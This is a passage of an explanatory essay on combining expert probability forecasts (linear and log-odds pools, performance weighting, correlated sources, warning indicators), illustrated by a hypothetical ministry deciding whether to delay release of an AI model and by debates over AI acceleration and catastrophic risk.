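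The two pools differ most in how they treat people who are nearly certain. If one analyst changes her answer from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent, the linear pool falls only from 7.6 to 7.4 per cent, but the log-odds pool falls from 3.6 to 2.3 per cent. If she says zero, the log-odds pool falls to zero, whatever the other nine think. An official who uses the log-odds pool has to forbid zeros, and should ask anyone who gives a very small probability to explain it.

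A mathematical result supports preferring log-odds in some settings. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of different, well-calibrated probability forecasts is itself miscalibrated, typically because it is underconfident. Suppose two people start from even odds and each finds an independent clue that justifies 80 per cent. Together the clues justify 94 per cent, but the average is still 80. Ville Satopää and colleagues corrected for this in 2014 by averaging log-odds and then moving the result further from 50 per cent. Their method beat several common alternatives when tested on forecasts of world events by more than 1,300 people.

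Pushing a pooled forecast further from 50 per cent makes sense only when the forecasters have separate evidence. If the ministry multiplied its pooled log-odds by 1.5, the estimate would fall from 3.6 per cent to 0.7 per cent. That would treat eight analysts who had read the same briefing as if each had independently found that the grid was safe.

### Giving specialists more than one vote

Suppose the ministry decides that each engineer should count four times. The linear pool then gives 16 per cent and the log-odds pool about 8.6. The median no longer gives a single answer, because half the votes are at 2 per cent and half at 30. But the weight of four is arbitrary, and specialists can be wrong in their own field, as the Army's rocket experts were in the dispute over Iraq's tubes.

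Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, devised a way for experts to earn the extra votes. Each expert first answers test questions from the same field, to which the organisers know the answers and the experts do not. The experts answer with ranges, such as one that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Cooke scores them on calibration, which is whether the truth falls inside their ranges as often as they claimed, and on how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight depends on both scores, and anyone whose calibration is too poor gets no weight. For example, an engineer whose ranges contained the answers to 18 of 20 questions about past attacks would keep her vote, while an analyst whose ranges contained only 9 would probably lose his.

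In 2008, Robert Clemen questioned whether performance weights beat a plain average on questions that had not been used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in 2017 on 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat the plain average in 26 of the 33, on a measure that rewards both accuracy and precision. Cooke helped to invent the method, so it would be good to see the same result from people who didn't. The method also needs test questions that resemble the real one. There are plenty for volcanoes and bridges, but past attacks on power grids may be a poor guide to attacks by a model that did not exist a year ago.

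Drazen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule in 2017 that needs no test questions. Each person answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In their best-known example, the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they too expect most people to say yes. So "no" gets more votes than the group predicted, and the rule correctly picks it.

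Suppose the two engineers on the ministry's ten-person panel say that an attack will happen, and the eight analysts say it won't. The analysts, who haven't heard the engineers' reasons, expect 5 per cent of the panel to predict an attack, and the engineers expect 20 per cent. The average expectation is 8 per cent, but the actual share is 20 per cent, so the rule sides with the engineers. If the engineers had been in the newspapers for months and everybody expected 30 per cent of the panel to agree with them, the same votes would fall short of that expectation and the rule would side with the analysts.

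The researchers tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and found that it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. All those questions had a definite answer that somebody could already know. The rule picks an answer and doesn't produce a probability, and it works best with many more than ten respondents. It is also poorly suited to arguments about AI risk, where everyone knows who the alarmed people are and what they will say.

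### Where the choice of rule decides the action

Suppose the ministry can delay the release for three months. The delay would cost £1 billion and would prevent an attack that would do £20 billion of damage. The delay is worth its cost if the probability of the attack is above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of £20 billion is £1 billion.

| Rule | Everyone counts once | Delay? | Each engineer counts four times | Delay? |
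|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | no | no single middle | unclear |
| Linear pool | 7.6% | yes | 16% | yes |
| Log-odds pool | 3.6% | no | 8.6% | yes |

If all the experts' forecasts get equal weight, the choice between two respectable formulas for combining them determines whether the model goes on sale. A minister who leaves that choice to a statistician has also delegated the decision about the sale, probably without either of them noticing.

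The official can ask how much weight an engineer would need, relative to an analyst, for the estimate to pass 5 per cent. With the log-odds pool, an engineer would have to count for about 1.8 analysts. With the linear pool, half an analyst is enough. So the choice of formula affects the decision to delay only if an engineer is worth between half an analyst and 1.8. If the panel agrees that people who have protected power grids for twenty years should count at least double on this question, it doesn't need to settle which formula is right.

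The threshold needs as much care as the estimate. If the delay would prevent only half of such attacks, it is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above 10 per cent, and only the linear pool with extra votes for the engineers gives an estimate that high. An official may also be willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster the country could not easily recover from, which lowers the threshold. The engineers know more than the analysts about how likely an attack is, but this gives them no special authority over how much the public should pay to avoid one.

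### Remembered and forgotten dissenters

Well-known dissents are a badly biased sample, because journalists are more likely to write about the ones that turn out to be right. Most people who argue for listening to dissenters can name some dissenters who were right, such as the centrifuge engineers of 2002 or the Israeli sergeant who warned about Hamas's plan. Suppose 10 of 100 dissents turn out to be right, and journalists later find 8 of those 10. Only one of the other 90 becomes well known for being wrong. A reader then knows of nine dissenters, eight of whom were right, and concludes that dissenters are usually right.

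A sceptic can make the same mistake in reverse. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists bold forecasts that failed, including Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Any group of forecasters would look unreliable if only its failures were listed.

Neither collection gives a success rate for dissent. To calculate one, someone would have to record every dissent when it is made, including the unremarkable ones, and later count how many were right. But even a low success rate would not show that dissent is worthless. In the ministry's example, the threshold for justifying the delay is one in twenty, so a dissenter who is right one time in ten is right often enough.

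### Ten people who share a source

The pools above count ten people as ten separate opinions, even if they have all read the same report. To correct for this, statisticians count a group of *n* people as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people, assuming that any two people's errors have the same correlation, *r*. At a correlation of 0.8, eight analysts count as about 1.2 independent people.

The engineers may share a source too. In 2002 the State Department's bureau and the Energy Department agreed about the tubes largely because one relied on the other's engineering. If the two engineers' forecasts are as correlated as the analysts', they count as 1.1 independent people, nearly as many as the eight analysts do. Pooling with these weights gives 15 per cent with the linear pool and 8 per cent with log-odds, almost the same as giving each engineer four votes. So a minister can reach these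 figures without believing that the engineers are cleverer than the analysts.

The correction assumes that the two groups' errors are independent. The correlation of 0.8 is a guess, since nobody can measure it from a single question. A panel can at least ask each member which evidence mattered most and count the separate sources. The published split over the origin of COVID-19 lacks this information.

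### Staff of the laboratories

METR's work at Anthropic shows unusually clearly both what laboratory staff know and what interests they have. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. The models' benchmark scores suggested that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, and METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

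METR had earlier checked Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. After seeing some unpublished material, METR (2026) wrote in its original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. So an official who simply discounts laboratory staff as alarmists, or as salesmen, would have misjudged at least one of these claims.

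Ignoring minority forecasts also has drawbacks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was surprised that METR's finding surprised anyone, including METR's own team. People inside the AI companies had been saying for months that development was accelerating. He thinks those who changed their forecasts in November should have done so earlier.

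It is better for governments to take the insiders' evidence and form their own estimate from it. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 times acceleration Anthropic had published because it included newer models that outsiders hadn't seen. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Both reasons may be sincere, but neither would prevent a few government specialists from reading the full version in confidence.

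### Rare catastrophes and very small probabilities

Track records help show whose forecasts to trust for ordinary events. If the analysts give each of nine similar but independent events a 2 per cent chance, the engineers give each 30 per cent, and none happens, the record favours the analysts by about 20 to 1. But if one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, it takes more than 3,300 uneventful years to favour the first as strongly. The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term fears to believe, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and opinions about risk by 2100.

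Ministers can't yet use track records to decide whom to believe about extinction, but they can use them to judge whether an expert understands the steps that could lead to it, such as how fast models improve or how often safeguards fail. If an expert has been wrong about all of these, there is less reason to believe her larger forecast.

Forecasters differ widely on the largest questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. A simple average of the two figures is 10 per cent, while averaging the log-odds gives 1.7 per cent. The two methods give answers that differ by a factor of six, and no past data exist for choosing between them.

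The weight given to a minority forecast may matter less than it seems, because the possible loss is so large. Even on the sceptics' own figure, a precaution that reliably prevents the catastrophe is worth taking if the loss is more than about 830 times the cost, as it surely is for human extinction. But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution. If a loss is a million times the cost of avoiding it, a probability above one in a million is enough, and anyone with a vivid story can claim that much. Suppose nine experts put the probability of a disaster at one in a million and the tenth expert puts it at 1 per cent. The linear pool gives about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from one person, while the log-odds pool gives about one in 400,000.

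There are several replies, none of them complete. One is that precautions can also end in disaster. A government that halts its own laboratories because of a one-in-a-million fear has to consider the one-in-a-million chance that a hostile rival takes the lead as a result, and such remote possibilities may largely cancel out. Another is to ask for a mechanism with steps that somebody can check. The engineers can explain which control systems an attacker would reach and how, while a person who says only that the probability "is not zero" has given no reason to prefer this danger to a thousand others. Officials can also start with cheap measures, which don't need an astronomical loss to justify them. These replies help with tiny probabilities, but they do little to answer the engineers' estimate of 30 per cent or the concerned group's 20 per cent, which are large, though they may be wrong.

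### Acting while the estimate stays at 2 per cent

The ministry may decide that the analysts are right and publish 2 per cent as its estimate, but still act on the engineers' forecast. Suppose a test would detect the danger 95 per cent of the time if it is real and give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time if it is not. After a positive result, the analysts should move from 2 to 16 per cent and the engineers from 30 to 80 per cent, so all ten would support the delay. After a negative result, the analysts should move to about 0.1 per cent and the engineers to 2.3 per cent, and all ten would be content to release the model.

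The test is worth buying on either side's figures. Without it, a panel member who puts the risk at 2 per cent would not delay the release, and her expected loss would be £400 million. If she tests first and delays only after a positive result, the expected cost of delays and missed attacks falls to £137 million, so the test is worth up to £263 million to her. For a member who puts the risk at 30 per cent, it is worth up to £345 million. A test that costs £100 million is therefore well below what it is worth to anyone on the panel, even though members' estimates of the risk still differ by a factor of 15.

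This works only if the test is good enough. If it caught the danger in just 80 per cent of cases, the engineers would still put the probability of danger at nearly 9 per cent after a negative result, and would still want the delay. Tests of AI models can easily be that weak. The ministry would benefit from asking the dissenters before the test what result would change their minds. If they say that none would, the ministry knows that the test won't settle the disagreement and can save the money it would have spent on it.

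When no such test exists, the ministry can set a warning indicator, an observation agreed in advance that triggers a particular step. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's study similarly looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their views the most. An indicator could also be based on LEAP's forecasts. A government that shared the experts' view in spring 2026 could have kept it and still decided to reconvene its panel if any model passed 3 hours on METR's measure before the autumn, in which case it would have had to reconvene the panel within weeks.

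An indicator needs a number, a date and someone responsible for acting on it. It keeps officials from changing course with every alarming headline. In the weeks after METR's report, several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward by years, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, published as thezvi, he worried that some people were overreacting and warned against any plan that would fail if the decisive events took longer. If a ministry had decided in October what a doubling of the pace would mean for its licences, testing budget and talks with other governments, it could have acted on the report without first settling who was right about 2027.
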